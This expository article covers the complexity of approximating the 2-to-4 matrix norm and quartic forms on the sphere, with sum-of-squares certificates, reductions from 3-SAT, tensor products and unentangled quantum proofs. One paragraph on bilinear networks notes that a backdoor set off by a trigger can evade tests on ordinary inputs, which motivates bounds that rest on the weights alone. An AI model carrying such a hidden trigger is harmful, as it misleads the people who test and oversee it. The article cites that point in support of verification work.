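# The hardness of approximately maximizing degree-four polynomials, and the 2-to-4 norm problem

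## The problem: the largest value of a degree-four polynomial on the sphere

The 2-to-4 norm of a matrix measures how much the matrix can stretch a vector. The input's length is measured by the Euclidean norm and the output's by the 4-norm, which is the fourth root of the sum of the entries' fourth powers. For a real matrix A with n rows and d columns, the 2-to-4 norm is the largest 4-norm of Ax over all vectors x of Euclidean length 1. Computing it exactly is hard, and nobody knows how closely a fast algorithm can approximate it. Hopkins and Tiegel (2026), in *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2→q Norm, and Applications*, connect that question to open problems about graphs, quantum proofs and the statistics of corrupted data.

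The entries of Ax are the dot products of x with the rows a₁, …, aₙ of A, so the fourth power of the norm has a plain formula:

‖A‖₂→₄⁴ = the maximum, over unit vectors x, of (a₁·x)⁴ + (a₂·x)⁴ + … + (aₙ·x)⁴

Expanding the right-hand side gives a polynomial in the d coordinates of x in which every term has degree exactly four. Such a polynomial is called a quartic form, and the norm problem is to find its maximum on the unit sphere. Scaling x by a factor t multiplies the form by t⁴, so a maximum of M on the sphere also gives a bound of M‖x‖⁴ for every other x.

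Barak, Brandão and colleagues (2014), in *Hypercontractivity, Sum-of-Squares Proofs, and their Applications*, began the study of how hard this norm is to approximate, and they move freely between the matrix and the polynomial. But some quartic forms, even some that are never negative, do not come from any matrix in this way. One example is x₁²x₂², because a sum of fourth powers with no x₁⁴ or x₂⁴ term must be zero. This is less of a problem for hardness proofs than it may seem, because Barak and colleagues also translate a general quartic problem into one about the 2-to-4 norm with little loss of precision.

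### From degree two to degree four

The problem is easy with squares in place of fourth powers. The sum of the (aᵢ·x)² equals xᵀ(AᵀA)x, and AᵀA is a symmetric matrix, so it has d eigenvectors at right angles. If x has coordinates y₁, …, y_d along those eigenvectors, the sum equals λ₁y₁² + … + λ_d y_d², where the λ's are the eigenvalues. The squares of the y's add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and its maximum is the largest of them. Standard software finds it quickly even for big matrices. The opposite extreme, measuring Ax by its largest entry, is even easier because the maximum is the length of the longest row.

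In general, no rotation of the axes removes all the cross terms from a quartic form, because the form has too many coefficients. A quadratic form in d variables has d(d+1)/2 coefficients, and a rotation has d(d−1)/2 free angles, which is just enough to remove every cross term and leave the d eigenvalues. For d = 100, a rotation has 4,950 free angles, while a quartic form has 4,421,275 coefficients.

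Hill-climbing also becomes unreliable. On the sphere, every peak of a quadratic form is a global maximum, so a search that always moves uphill reaches the maximum from almost any starting point. The quartic form w₁x₁⁴ + … + w_d x_d⁴, with positive weights, has a separate peak on every axis, of height w₁, w₂ and so on, so the search can stop at a peak that isn't the highest. The maximum here is just the largest weight, but the peaks are hard to find from the formula once the variables are mixed together. Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues (2016) note in *Weak Decoupling, Polynomial Folds, and Approximate Optimization over the Sphere* that the degree-two problem amounts to computing a matrix norm, which can be done efficiently, while the problem for higher degrees is NP-hard (a term explained in the section on running times below).

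The same step from two to four arises in neural networks. Most networks apply functions to their intermediate values that leave no compact formula for the output. If the units instead square their inputs, or multiply two of them together, the output is an explicit polynomial whose coefficients come from the weights. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) analyses one multiplying layer. The layer's output in any chosen direction is a quadratic form, and an eigenvalue computation on the weights shows which inputs drive it. Stacking such layers still gives a polynomial, which *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) presents as a main attraction for interpretability, but the degree grows. By the formula in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025), two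 layers of squaring units followed by a linear layer give a polynomial of degree four. Statements that rest on the weights alone are desirable because a backdoor, meaning behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, can escape any test on ordinary inputs, as *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) explains. A bound on the output over all inputs of a given size would be such a statement, and for two squaring layers it is a bound on a quartic form.

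### An example in two variables

Let A have the rows (1,0) and (0,1). The quartic form is x₁⁴ + x₂⁴. On the unit circle x₁² + x₂² = 1, and squaring both sides gives

x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ = 1 − 2x₁²x₂².

The maximum is 1, at the four points where the circle meets the axes. The minimum is 1/2, on the diagonals, where x₁² and x₂² both equal 1/2.

Now add two more rows, (1,1)/√2 and (1,−1)/√2. They contribute

(x₁+x₂)⁴/4 + (x₁−x₂)⁴/4 = x₁⁴/2 + 3x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴/2,

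and the total for all four rows is

1.5x₁⁴ + 3x₁²x₂² + 1.5x₂⁴ = 1.5(x₁² + x₂²)².

The polynomial equals 1.5 everywhere on the unit circle, because the new rows contribute most exactly where the old ones contribute least, and the variations cancel. The 2-to-4 norm of the four-row matrix is therefore the fourth root of 1.5, about 1.107, and every unit vector attains it.

The eigenvalues of AᵀA don't reveal this difference between the two matrices. AᵀA is the identity for the two-row matrix and twice the identity for the four-row matrix, so both quadratic forms are constant on the circle. Only at degree four does the two-row matrix have preferred directions while the four-row matrix has none. The polynomial 1.5(x₁² + x₂²)² also appears in a proof by Barak and colleagues, who use it to replace complex numbers with pairs of real ones. They get it from a six-row matrix, which is the four-row matrix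 with each axis row split into two smaller copies, so different lists of rows can define the same polynomial.

### Factors, gaps and errors

If the exact maximum is too hard to compute, an algorithm may still be able to estimate it. An algorithm approximates the norm within a factor c if its answer, after scaling by a fixed constant, is always at least the norm and at most c times the norm. Some papers state the factor for the norm and others for the polynomial's maximum, which is the fourth power of the norm. A factor of c for the norm is therefore a factor of c⁴ for the maximum, so 2 becomes 16 and 1.1 becomes about 1.46.

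The two factors are easy to confuse. Bhattiprolu and colleagues cite a known polynomial-time method with a value factor of about d for quartic forms in d variables. Hopkins and Tiegel start from a simple method with a norm factor of d^(1/4), which is equivalent to a value factor of d, and improve it to d^(1/8), which is equivalent to a value factor of √d. At d = 10,000, the improved norm factor is only about 3.2, but the value factor is 100.

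Hardness proofs use a yes-or-no version of the task. In the gap problem with factor γ, the input is a matrix A whose norm is either at least γ or at most 1, and the algorithm must decide which. Either answer is acceptable for matrices in between. Hopkins and Tiegel define approximation this way, and it is nearly equivalent to estimating the norm. An estimate that is never too small and always less than γ times too large solves the gap problem, because it is below γ when the norm is at most 1 and at least γ when the norm is at least γ. Conversely, an algorithm for the gap problem can be run on A divided by each of a series of thresholds, and the threshold at which the answer changes from "large" to "small" gives the norm to within a factor of about γ. A proof that the gap problem is hard therefore shows that estimating the norm this accurately is also hard.

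All of these guarantees are multiplicative, meaning that the permitted error shrinks with the quantity being approximated. An additive guarantee permits a fixed error, in units that depend on the matrix. Barak and colleagues give an algorithm whose output lies between the true maximum and the true maximum plus ε·σ²r², where σ is the largest singular value of A (the most that A stretches any unit vector) and r is the length of its longest row. The product σ²r² is a natural unit because it is an upper bound on the maximum. The sum of the (aᵢ·x)⁴ is at most the largest (aᵢ·x)², which is at most r², times the sum of the (aᵢ·x)², which is at most σ². For the four-row matrix, σ²r² is 2 and the true maximum is 1.5.

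In many dimensions, the unit σ²r² can be much larger than the maximum being approximated. For example, n rows of length 1 can be spread so evenly over the sphere that the quartic form is again constant, with the value 3n/(d(d+2)). For those rows σ²r² is n/d, which is larger by a factor of (d+2)/3. At d = 1,000, an additive guarantee with ε = 0.01 therefore permits an error of more than three times the true maximum. So a good additive algorithm can exist even when multiplicative approximation is hard. *Estimating operator norms using covering nets* (2015) gives an additive algorithm for the 2-to-s norm for every s above 2. It runs in polynomial time for each fixed error, but for s = 4 its approximation is worse than that of Barak and colleagues.

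### Running times and reductions

On a circle, one can find the maximum by trying many points. On a sphere in d dimensions, the number of points in a grid of any fixed fineness grows exponentially with d, so the search soon becomes infeasible. In a practical method, the work grows more slowly with the size of the input, which here is roughly the number of rows n.

A running time is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. It is quasi-polynomial if the exponent may grow, but only like a power of log n, as in n^(log n). It is subexponential if it grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every positive constant c, as 2^(√n) does. When n is one million, n² is 10¹², n^(log n) is about 10¹²⁰ (with logarithms to base 2), 2^(√n) is about 10³⁰¹, and 2ⁿ has over 300,000 digits. Quasi-polynomial time is therefore impractical at that size, though in theory it is far from exponential.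 The additive algorithm of Barak and colleagues runs in quasi-polynomial time for each fixed ε.

One usually shows that a problem is hard by relating it to another problem. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of N true-or-false variables makes every clause of a logical formula true, where a clause is an expression such as "p or not q or r". A computer can check one setting quickly, but there are 2^N settings to try. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. This would mean that P = NP, which most complexity theorists do not expect.

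A reduction is a procedure that converts instances of one problem into instances of another. For the 2-to-4 norm, a reduction would convert a 3-SAT formula into a matrix whose norm is at least γ if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1 if it is not. Solving the gap problem for that matrix would then reveal whether the formula is satisfiable. If the reduction runs in polynomial time, the gap problem is NP-hard.

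The size of the matrix the reduction produces is just as important. Suppose a formula in N variables becomes a matrix with 2^(√N) rows. A polynomial-time algorithm for the norm would then decide 3-SAT in time 2^(O(√N)), meaning 2 to some constant multiple of √N. That would be much faster than trying all 2^N settings of the variables, but it would not imply P = NP. So such a reduction proves hardness only under the assumption that 3-SAT takes longer than that. Most known results about the norm involve a tradeoff between the size of the gap and the size of the matrix.

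### Finding a good vector and ruling out a better one

The polynomial's value at any vector x on the sphere is a lower bound on the maximum, and anyone can check it by substitution. But neither this value nor a long failed search rules out a better vector elsewhere, because the best vector may sit on a narrow peak that the search never came near.

Proving an upper bound requires an argument that covers the whole sphere. For the two-row matrix, the polynomial x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ is at most 1 on the circle because 1 − x₁⁴ − x₂⁴ = 2x₁²x₂² = (√2·x₁x₂)², which cannot be negative. The polynomial equals 1 at (1,0), so its maximum is exactly 1. Writing the difference between the bound and the polynomial as a square is the simplest case of a sum-of-squares certificate, the main tool for proving upper bounds of this kind.

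Hopkins and Tiegel set two conditions on a certification algorithm. Its output must be at least the true norm for every matrix, which they call soundness. When the norm is at most 1, the output must also be no larger than the factor γ, which they call completeness. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that always returned some enormous number would have it. An algorithm that meets both conditions solves the gap problem with factor γ, except possibly exactly at the boundary.

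The paper's own algorithm uses one short list of candidate vectors to bound the norm from both sides. The best vector on the list gives a lower bound, and the true norm is provably at most d^(1/8) times the value that vector achieves. Hill-climbing finds vectors but gives no upper bound, while an upper bound such as σ²r² comes with no vector that nearly achieves it. Someone who wants to keep a network's output below a limit on every input needs the upper bound.

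### Spiky vectors and hypercontractivity

A vector of Euclidean length 1 has a larger 4-norm when its weight is concentrated in fewer entries. The coordinate vector (1, 0, …, 0) has everything in one entry, and its 4-norm is 1. The flat vector has all n entries equal to 1/√n. Each entry contributes 1/n² to the sum of fourth powers, so the 4-norm is n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 when n = 10,000. The 4-norm of every unit vector in n dimensions lies between n^(−1/4) and 1.

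These are counting norms, which add up the entries' powers. Much of the literature uses expectation norms, which average them. The vector of all ones then has 2-norm 1 and 4-norm 1, and the spiky vector (√n, 0, …, 0) has 2-norm 1 and 4-norm n^(1/4). Averaging multiplies the ratio of 4-norm to 2-norm by n^(1/4) for every vector, so it doesn't change how vectors rank by this ratio or any approximation factor. With expectation norms, a bound such as "the ratio is at most 2" means the same in every dimension. Hopkins and Tiegel use a mixed convention, averaging over the entries of Ax but keeping the plain Euclidean length for x, so a reader comparing theorems across papers has to check which convention each one uses.

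If the columns of A are perpendicular unit vectors, then Ax runs over all the unit vectors in their span as x runs over the unit sphere, and the 2-to-4 norm is the 4-norm of the spikiest one. Barak and colleagues call a p-to-q norm hypercontractive when p is less than q, after a family of inequalities of that name. A subspace is hypercontractive if the ratio of the expectation 4-norm to the expectation 2-norm stays below a constant however large n becomes, so it contains no very spiky vector. As a small example, the two columns of the four-row matrix span a plane on which every vector has a ratio of 1.107, whereas a coordinate vector in four dimensions has a ratio of 1.414.

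A subspace cannot be both large and hypercontractive. Barak and colleagues give the intuition with d orthogonal vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1. If we flip the signs of vectors as needed to make every first entry +1, and then add the vectors, the first entry of the sum is d. The sum's expectation 4-norm is therefore at least d/n^(1/4), while its expectation 2-norm is only √d. The ratio is at least √d/n^(1/4), which exceeds any constant once d is much larger than √n. The difficult cases are therefore subspaces of moderate dimension, which may or may not contain a vector with a few unusually large entries.

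Looking for a spike is a relaxed form of looking for a sparse vector, one with few nonzero entries. If a fraction μ of a vector's entries are ones and the rest are zeros, its ratio is μ^(−1/4). Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2013), in *Rounding Sum-of-Squares Relaxations*, call any vector with at least that ratio analytically sparse at level μ. The relaxation replaces the count of nonzero entries, which jumps when an entry reaches zero, with a smooth polynomial of degree four.

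*Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms* (2018) links spiky vectors to random walks and graph expansion, where such a vector indicates a small group of vertices that a walk is slow to leave. In statistics, the rows of A are data points, and Hopkins and Tiegel interpret the norm, up to scaling, as the largest fourth moment of the data in any direction. A large value means that a few extreme points contribute most of the fourth moment in some direction.

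## What is NP-hard outright

Barak and colleagues proved that very precise estimates of the 2-to-4 norm are NP-hard. Their reduction takes a 3-SAT formula with N variables and a number of clauses proportional to N. In polynomial time it produces a matrix whose norm is at least C if the formula is satisfiable and at most c if it is not, where

C/c > 1 + 1/(N · polylog N)

and polylog N stands for a fixed power of log N. Up to logarithms, the exponent of N is therefore 1. Hopkins and Tiegel, writing in May 2026, still listed nothing stronger that rests on P ≠ NP alone.

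The theorem excludes a scheme that approximates the norm within a factor of 1 + ε in time polynomial in both the matrix size and 1/ε. Such a scheme could decide 3-SAT with ε set to 1/N². The theorem does not exclude an algorithm that is always within 1% of the norm, or a scheme that takes time n^(1/ε). Excluding those requires a gap that stays constant as N grows. So far, only the reduction described in the next section has produced such gaps, and it uses much larger matrices.

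### The norm as a tensor problem

The proof starts by letting the four factors in each fourth power vary separately. Define

T(x, y, z, w) = the sum over the rows aᵢ of (aᵢ·x)(aᵢ·y)(aᵢ·z)(aᵢ·w).

This is a multilinear form, meaning it is linear in each argument, and its coefficients make up an array with four indices, a 4-tensor. The injective tensor norm of T is its maximum when all four arguments are unit vectors. Setting the arguments equal gives back the quartic form, so the injective norm is at least ‖A‖₂→₄⁴. By Hölder's inequality, the sum of the entrywise products of four lists is at most the product of their 4-norms. Each list here has 4-norm at most ‖A‖₂→₄, so the injective norm is also at most ‖A‖₂→₄⁴, and the two are equal.

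A second version groups the arguments in pairs. It maximizes the sum of (aᵢᵀZaᵢ)² over d-by-d matrices Z whose squared entries add up to 1. If Z must have rank one, so that its entries are products xⱼyₖ, the maximum is ‖A‖₂→₄⁴, reached when x = y is a unit vector that maximizes ‖Ax‖₄. Without the rank restriction, the sum is a quadratic form in the d² entries of Z, and its maximum is the largest eigenvalue of that form's matrix.

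The four-row matrix from the previous section shows the difference. Its quartic form equals 1.5 on the whole circle. If Z is the identity divided by √2, which has rank two, each of the four rows has length 1 and contributes 1/2, for a total of 2. The eigenvalue computation therefore returns 2 instead of the true answer, 1.5, because it ignores the rank-one restriction that makes the norm problem hard. In quantum mechanics, such a table describes two particles, which are unentangled only when its rank is one.

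### The lift from general tensors

The known hardness results concern a more general problem of the same form. The input is a symmetric (or complex Hermitian) matrix M with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, acting on m-by-m tables, and the task is to maximize the quadratic form ⟨Z, MZ⟩ over rank-one tables Z of length 1. This is equivalent to computing the injective norm of an arbitrary 3-tensor. Barak and colleagues start from a theorem of Le Gall, Nakagawa and Nishimura, who converted a 3-SAT formula into such a matrix M. The maximum over rank-one tables is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1 − δ otherwise, where δ = 1/(N · polylog N).

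Such an M need not correspond to a sum of fourth powers. One can repair this by adding a multiple of (x₁² + … + x_d²)², which is constant on the sphere. For example,

x₁²x₂² + (x₁² + x₂²)²/4 = ((x₁+x₂)⁴ + (x₁−x₂)⁴)/8.

The right-hand side is a sum of fourth powers, unlike the left-hand term x₁²x₂². But the maximum on the circle rises from 1/4 to 1/2, so a 10% difference between two maxima of this size would shrink to 5%. The loss is far greater in high dimensions, where Barak and colleagues warn that straightforward conversions magnify errors by a factor polynomial in the dimension, which would hide even a constant gap.

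Their lift avoids this. It takes a list of about m² vectors z₁, z₂, … whose fourth-power averages match those of a random vector. For each pair, it forms a rank-one table from zᵢ and zⱼ, applies the square root of M to it, and uses the result as a row of the new matrix. This gives about m⁴ rows of length m². A last step replaces the complex entries with real ones, which multiplies the number of rows by six and doubles the number of columns.

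For an input table X of length 1, let Y be the table √M X, with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. The fourth power of the output's 4-norm then works out to

½(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² + ½(σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …).

If the formula is satisfiable, some rank-one X satisfies MX = X. Then Y = X, the only nonzero singular value is 1, and the total is 1. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the first half is at most ½, because √M never lengthens a table. In the second half, the sum of the σ⁴ is at most σ₁², which measures how much of Y lies along the best rank-one table and is at most 1 − δ by assumption. The total is therefore at most 1 − δ/2. An entangled input does no better, because spreading its weight over several singular values lowers the sum of their fourth powers.

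So the lift only halves the gap, and the gap in the theorem is tiny because the starting gap was already tiny. A starting gap of 1 against 1/2 would become 1 against 3/4, in a matrix of polynomial size.

In *An Argmax Principle for Sum-of-Squares Relaxations on the Sphere*, Jeronimo, Wu and Xu (2026) describe the source instances as having m ≈ N and δ ≈ 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. For N = 1,000, ignoring the logarithms and the complex-to-real step, the lifted matrix has about 10¹² rows and 10⁶ columns. The polynomial's maximum is either 1 or at most 0.9995, and the norm is either 1 or at most about 0.999875. The lemma as printed states the bound 1 − δ/2 for the norm, but its proof gives that bound for the norm's fourth power, which changes only a constant. In terms of the number of columns d, the gap is about 1/√d.

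### Multiplying matrices to widen the gap

A standard way to enlarge a gap is to combine an instance with copies of itself. The Kronecker product A⊗B has one row for every pair of rows (aᵢ, bⱼ), containing all products of an entry of aᵢ with an entry of bⱼ. Its 2-to-4 norm is ‖A‖₂→₄ · ‖B‖₂→₄. The norm is at least this large because the products of the entries of the best unit vectors x for A and y for B form a unit vector that achieves this value.

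For the other direction, write an arbitrary unit input as a table Z with rows z₁, z₂, …. The output entries are aᵢᵀZbⱼ.

1. Fix j. The vector Zbⱼ is an input to A, so the sum over i of (aᵢᵀZbⱼ)⁴ is at most ‖A‖₂→₄⁴ · ‖Zbⱼ‖⁴.
2. It remains to bound the sum over j of ‖Zbⱼ‖⁴. Each ‖Zbⱼ‖² is the sum over k of (zₖ·bⱼ)². For each k, list the numbers (zₖ·bⱼ)² as j varies. By the triangle inequality, the Euclidean length of the sum of these lists is at most the sum of their lengths.
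3. The k-th list has length at most ‖B‖₂→₄² · ‖zₖ‖², by the definition of the norm of B. The ‖zₖ‖² add up to 1, so the total length is at most ‖B‖₂→₄², and squaring it gives ‖B‖₂→₄⁴.

Harrow and Montanaro proved this earlier for the 2-to-4 norm, using an argument about quantum proofs. *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms* gives an elementary convexity proof for every p-to-q norm with p at most q, and the steps above are a special case of that proof.

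Combining k copies of a matrix with n rows raises a gap of γ to γᵏ and produces a matrix with nᵏ rows. For example, eight copies raise a gap of 1.1 to about 2.14, and n⁸ is still polynomial in n. Any constant gap above 1 can therefore be amplified to any larger constant.

Widening a gap of 1 + 1/N to 2, by contrast, takes a number of copies proportional to N. In the example with N = 1,000, widening the norm gap from 1.000125 to 2 takes about 5,500 copies and produces a matrix with more than 10^66,000 rows, whereas trying every setting of the variables takes only about 10³⁰¹ steps. For the reduction to stay polynomial, the number of copies must be a constant k, which widens the gap only to about 1 + k/N.

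Products also show that polynomial-time algorithms achieve either every constant factor above 1 or none. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm approximated the norm within a factor of 100. Running it on the product of k copies of the input and taking the k-th root of the answer would give a factor of 100^(1/k), which is about 1.047 for k = 100. The 2-to-4 norm therefore cannot have an intermediate threshold like the 8/7 that limits the approximation of 3-SAT.

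### Other p-to-q norms

The p-to-q norm measures the input by its p-norm and the output by its q-norm. By duality, the p-to-q norm of A equals the q*-to-p* norm of its transpose, where p* = p/(p−1). For example, the 2-to-4 norm of A is the 4/3-to-2 norm of its transpose. In the table, γᵣ is the r-norm of a standard normal random variable, which is about 0.798 for r = 1 and 1 for r = 2. All factors are for approximating the norm itself.

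| Case | Achievable in polynomial time | NP-hard |
|---|---|---|
| p = q = 2, or p = 1, or q = ∞ | The exact norm | Nothing |
| Other p ≥ q, with 2 between q and p | A constant, at most 1.783 | Any factor below 1/(γ_p* · γ_q) |
| Other p ≥ q, with 2 outside [q, p] | A power of the dimension | Every constant |
| Other p < q, with 2 outside [p, q] | A power of the dimension | Every constant |
| 2-to-4 | d^(1/8) | 1 + 1/(N · polylog N) |

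*Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms* proves the hardness in the second and fourth rows and credits the third to Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan. For p < q, the reduction is deterministic when p is above 2 and q is an even integer, and by duality in the dual cases. Otherwise it is randomized, so it shows only that a polynomial-time algorithm would give a randomized one for all of NP. The second row is nearly settled, because *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies* (Ghosh, 2025) gives an algorithm whose factor is within 15% of the hardness bound for every pair (p, q) in that row.

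Multiplicativity cannot hold throughout the second row unless P = NP. The ∞-to-1 norm is NP-hard to approximate within any factor below π/2 (about 1.571), and it can be approximated within 1.783 in polynomial time. If the norm of a product equaled the product of the norms there too, combining a few copies of an instance would raise the hard factor above 1.783.

### Why the proof stops at p = 2

The theorem that covers the 2.1-to-4 norm does not extend to the 2-to-4 norm by continuity, and its proof shows why. The proof starts from the problem of labelling the vertices of a graph to satisfy a constraint on each edge, and encodes it as a symmetric matrix A. If some labelling satisfies every constraint, A leaves unchanged some vector in which each entry is +1 or −1. If every labelling violates most constraints, the 2-to-r norm of A, in expectation norms, is at most slightly above γᵣ for every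 r from 1 up to 2. By duality, this makes the p-to-2 norm hard to approximate within 1/γ_p* for p above 2.

The next step multiplies A by a tall random matrix B for which the q-norm of By is nearly proportional to the Euclidean norm of y. The p-to-q norm of BA is then nearly proportional to the p-to-2 norm of A, so it is also hard to approximate. Taking products of copies of the matrix raises the gap to any constant.

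The starting gap 1/γ_p* is about 1.149 for p = 4, 1.106 for p = 3 and 1.017 for p = 2.1. Each of these is enough, because copies amplify any constant above 1. At p = 2 the gap is exactly 1, so copies can't amplify it. The 2-to-q norm of BA is then proportional to the 2-to-2 norm of A, which can be found by computing an eigenvalue. The exponent in the reduction's running time also grows without limit as p approaches 2.

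Sparse solutions are an obstacle to a more direct reduction to the 2-to-4 norm. The usual encoding gives each vertex its own block of coordinates, and the intended solution puts equal weight on every block so that it records a label for every vertex. But for a fixed 2-norm, the 4-norm is larger when the weight is concentrated in fewer entries, so a solution with all its weight in one entry scores higher, even though it labels only one vertex. The proof for p above 2 avoids this problem because its first step uses an output norm below 2, which is larger for spread-out vectors.

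*Inapproximability of Finding Sparse Vectors in Codes, Subspaces, and Lattices* (2024) proves that, under randomized reductions, it is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor the number of nonzero entries in the sparsest nonzero vector of a real subspace. The 4-norm is a smoother measure of sparsity than this count. The paper says that problems with such smooth measures appear to be beyond current techniques based on probabilistically checkable proofs, which are the usual source of constant-factor hardness.

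*Inapproximability of ℓ1 → ℓ2 Subspace Distortion* (Bhattiprolu, 2026) proves hardness for one smooth measure, the largest ratio of 2-norm to 1-norm over a subspace. No polynomial-time algorithm approximates this ratio within any constant, or even within 2^((log n)^(1−ε)), unless randomized quasi-polynomial algorithms solve all of NP. The proof detects sparse vectors by sampling random sets of coordinates of sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the whole vector, because a sparse vector that small samples miss shows up in larger ones.

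This comes close to the 2-to-4 norm in its dual form, the 4/3-to-2 norm, but the new theorem covers only input norms at or very near 1, well away from 4/3. It also restricts the vector to a subspace, while the norm problem applies a matrix to an unrestricted vector. That restriction can matter a great deal. Without it, the 1-to-2 norm is easy to compute, because it is the length of the matrix's longest column. Bhattiprolu writes that proving hardness for p-to-2 norms with p below 2 appears to require additional ideas, even after extending the subspace result to those p.

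### Arbitrary quartic forms

A classical theorem of Motzkin and Straus gives a much shorter hardness proof for general quartic forms. Given a graph with d vertices, let p(x) be the sum of 2xᵢ²xⱼ² over its edges ij. The maximum of p on the unit sphere is 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest clique, a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. For a triangle, the maximum is 2/3, reached when x₁² = x₂² = x₃² = 1/3. Finding the largest clique is NP-hard, so maximizing quartic forms is too.

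This gives a wider gap than the one known for the 2-to-4 norm. Ghosh recalls Håstad's theorem that the largest independent set, which is a clique in the complementary graph, is hard to approximate within d^(1−ε) for every ε above 0. Since ω lies between 1 and d, the hard cases must have ω at least d^(1−ε) or at most d^ε. The corresponding maxima differ by a factor of about 1 + d^(−ε), which approaches 1 more slowly than 1 + 1/√d does when ε is small.

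However, the argument cannot prove hardness of approximation within a constant factor above 1. Replacing each xᵢ² by a weight turns the form into a quadratic without square terms, and Bhattiprolu notes that polynomial-time algorithms approximate the maximum of such quadratics within every fixed factor above 1. The argument also does not apply directly to the 2-to-4 norm, because these forms, like x₁²x₂², are not sums of fourth powers.

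Terms can cancel when coefficients have mixed signs, and the known algorithms do worse on such polynomials. Ghosh gives algorithms that approximate the largest absolute value of a quartic form in time d^(O(q)), where increasing q improves accuracy but takes more time. The approximation factor is about d/q for arbitrary signs and about √(d/q) when no coefficient is negative. *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms* reported in 2018 that no constant-factor hardness result was available, even for general polynomials on the sphere. Jeronimo and colleagues, surveying the subject in August 2026, trace its basic hardness to reductions from discrete problems like the one above and to the work of Barak and colleagues.

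### The search for a constant gap

No proof published up to November 2026 shows that approximating the 2-to-4 norm within a constant factor is NP-hard. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results that an OpenAI model produced by early October, lists 40 families of results in theoretical computer science, including the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. None of their titles mentions the 2-to-4 norm or small-set expansion, the graph problem from which the norm's known conditional hardness is derived.

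A polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to the rank-one problem for M with constant δ would be enough to prove NP-hardness, since the lift and the product theorem would then keep the matrix polynomial in size. In quantum terms, this would let a verifier check a 3-SAT solution from two unentangled quantum proofs of logarithmic length with a constant chance of catching an error. The power of two such proofs is poorly understood. *A quantum oracle separation between QMA(2) and QMA* (2026) observes that, after 25 years, essentially all anyone knows about the corresponding class QMA(2) is that it lies between QMA, which allows one quantum proof, and NEXP, which allows classical proofs of exponential length.

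The missing reduction may also not exist. Jeronimo and colleagues point out that nothing currently rules out a quasi-polynomial algorithm for the rank-one problem at constant δ, and Hopkins and Tiegel say the same of approximating the 2-to-4 norm within a constant factor. If the norm had such an algorithm, this approximation could be NP-hard only if every problem in NP also had a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

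## From 3-SAT to the 2-to-4 norm by way of quantum proofs

The gap can be constant if the matrix is allowed to be much larger than the formula. In a second reduction, Barak and colleagues convert the same kind of 3-SAT formula into a matrix with exp(√N · polylog N) rows, and the ratio C/c between the norms in the satisfiable and unsatisfiable cases can be any constant. A polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the norm within a constant factor would therefore decide such formulas in time exp(√N · polylog N), whereas trying every assignment takes 2^N steps.

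Barak and colleagues presented this implication as a hardness theorem by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes time exponential in N. A result of October 2026 refuted that conjecture, but the implication still holds because it needs no unproved assumption.

The reduction runs on an ordinary computer, but the argument that it works comes from work in quantum computing on how short a proof can be if it consists of separate quantum systems.

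### States, measurements and entanglement

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. The state of t qubits is a unit vector with 2^t complex coordinates, so 20 qubits have about a million. Nobody can read these coordinates directly. A measurement uses a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the space and returns one of them at random, each with probability equal to the squared size of its dot product with the state. More generally, a measurement that either accepts or rejects corresponds to a matrix M with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, and it accepts the state z with probability ⟨z, Mz⟩.

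The joint state of two systems with m coordinates each has m² coordinates, which form an m-by-m table of length 1. If the table has rank one, with entries xⱼyₖ, the systems have separate states x and y, and the joint state is called a product state. Otherwise the joint state is entangled. The standard example of two entangled qubits is the 2-by-2 identity matrix divided by √2, for which the eigenvalue computation in the previous section returned 2 instead of 1.5.

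The largest acceptance probability over all joint states is the largest eigenvalue of M. The largest over product states is the answer to the previous section's rank-one problem for M. Jeronimo and colleagues call this second maximum the separable value, h_sep(M), because a random mixture of product states is a separable state. Mixing cannot raise the maximum, since a mixture's acceptance probability is an average over the product states in it. Estimating h_sep(M) is the best separable state problem.

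### Proofs in unentangled parts

A problem belongs to the class QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, if a polynomial-time quantum algorithm (the verifier) can check a proof that is a quantum state. When the answer is yes, the verifier accepts some state of polynomially many qubits with probability at least 2/3. When the answer is no, it accepts every state with probability at most 1/3. In QMA(k), the verifier receives k states that are guaranteed not to be entangled with one another.

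The guarantee matters for quantum proofs because, as Aaronson, Beigi and colleagues explain in *The Power of Unentanglement* (2008), a single prover who sends k of them could cheat by entangling them. It would add nothing for ordinary proofs, since one prover could send all k as a single longer proof.

The guarantee that the two proofs are unentangled may allow much shorter proofs. If every satisfiable formula had an ordinary proof of b bits, a computer could decide satisfiability by trying all 2^b candidates. For a single quantum proof of b qubits, it could instead compute the best acceptance probability, which is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with 2^b rows. With two unentangled proofs, the best acceptance probability is h_sep(M), and no known algorithm computes that in time polynomial in the size of M. So if two short unentangled proofs can establish that a long formula is satisfiable,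 computing h_sep is at least as hard as deciding whether the formula is satisfiable.

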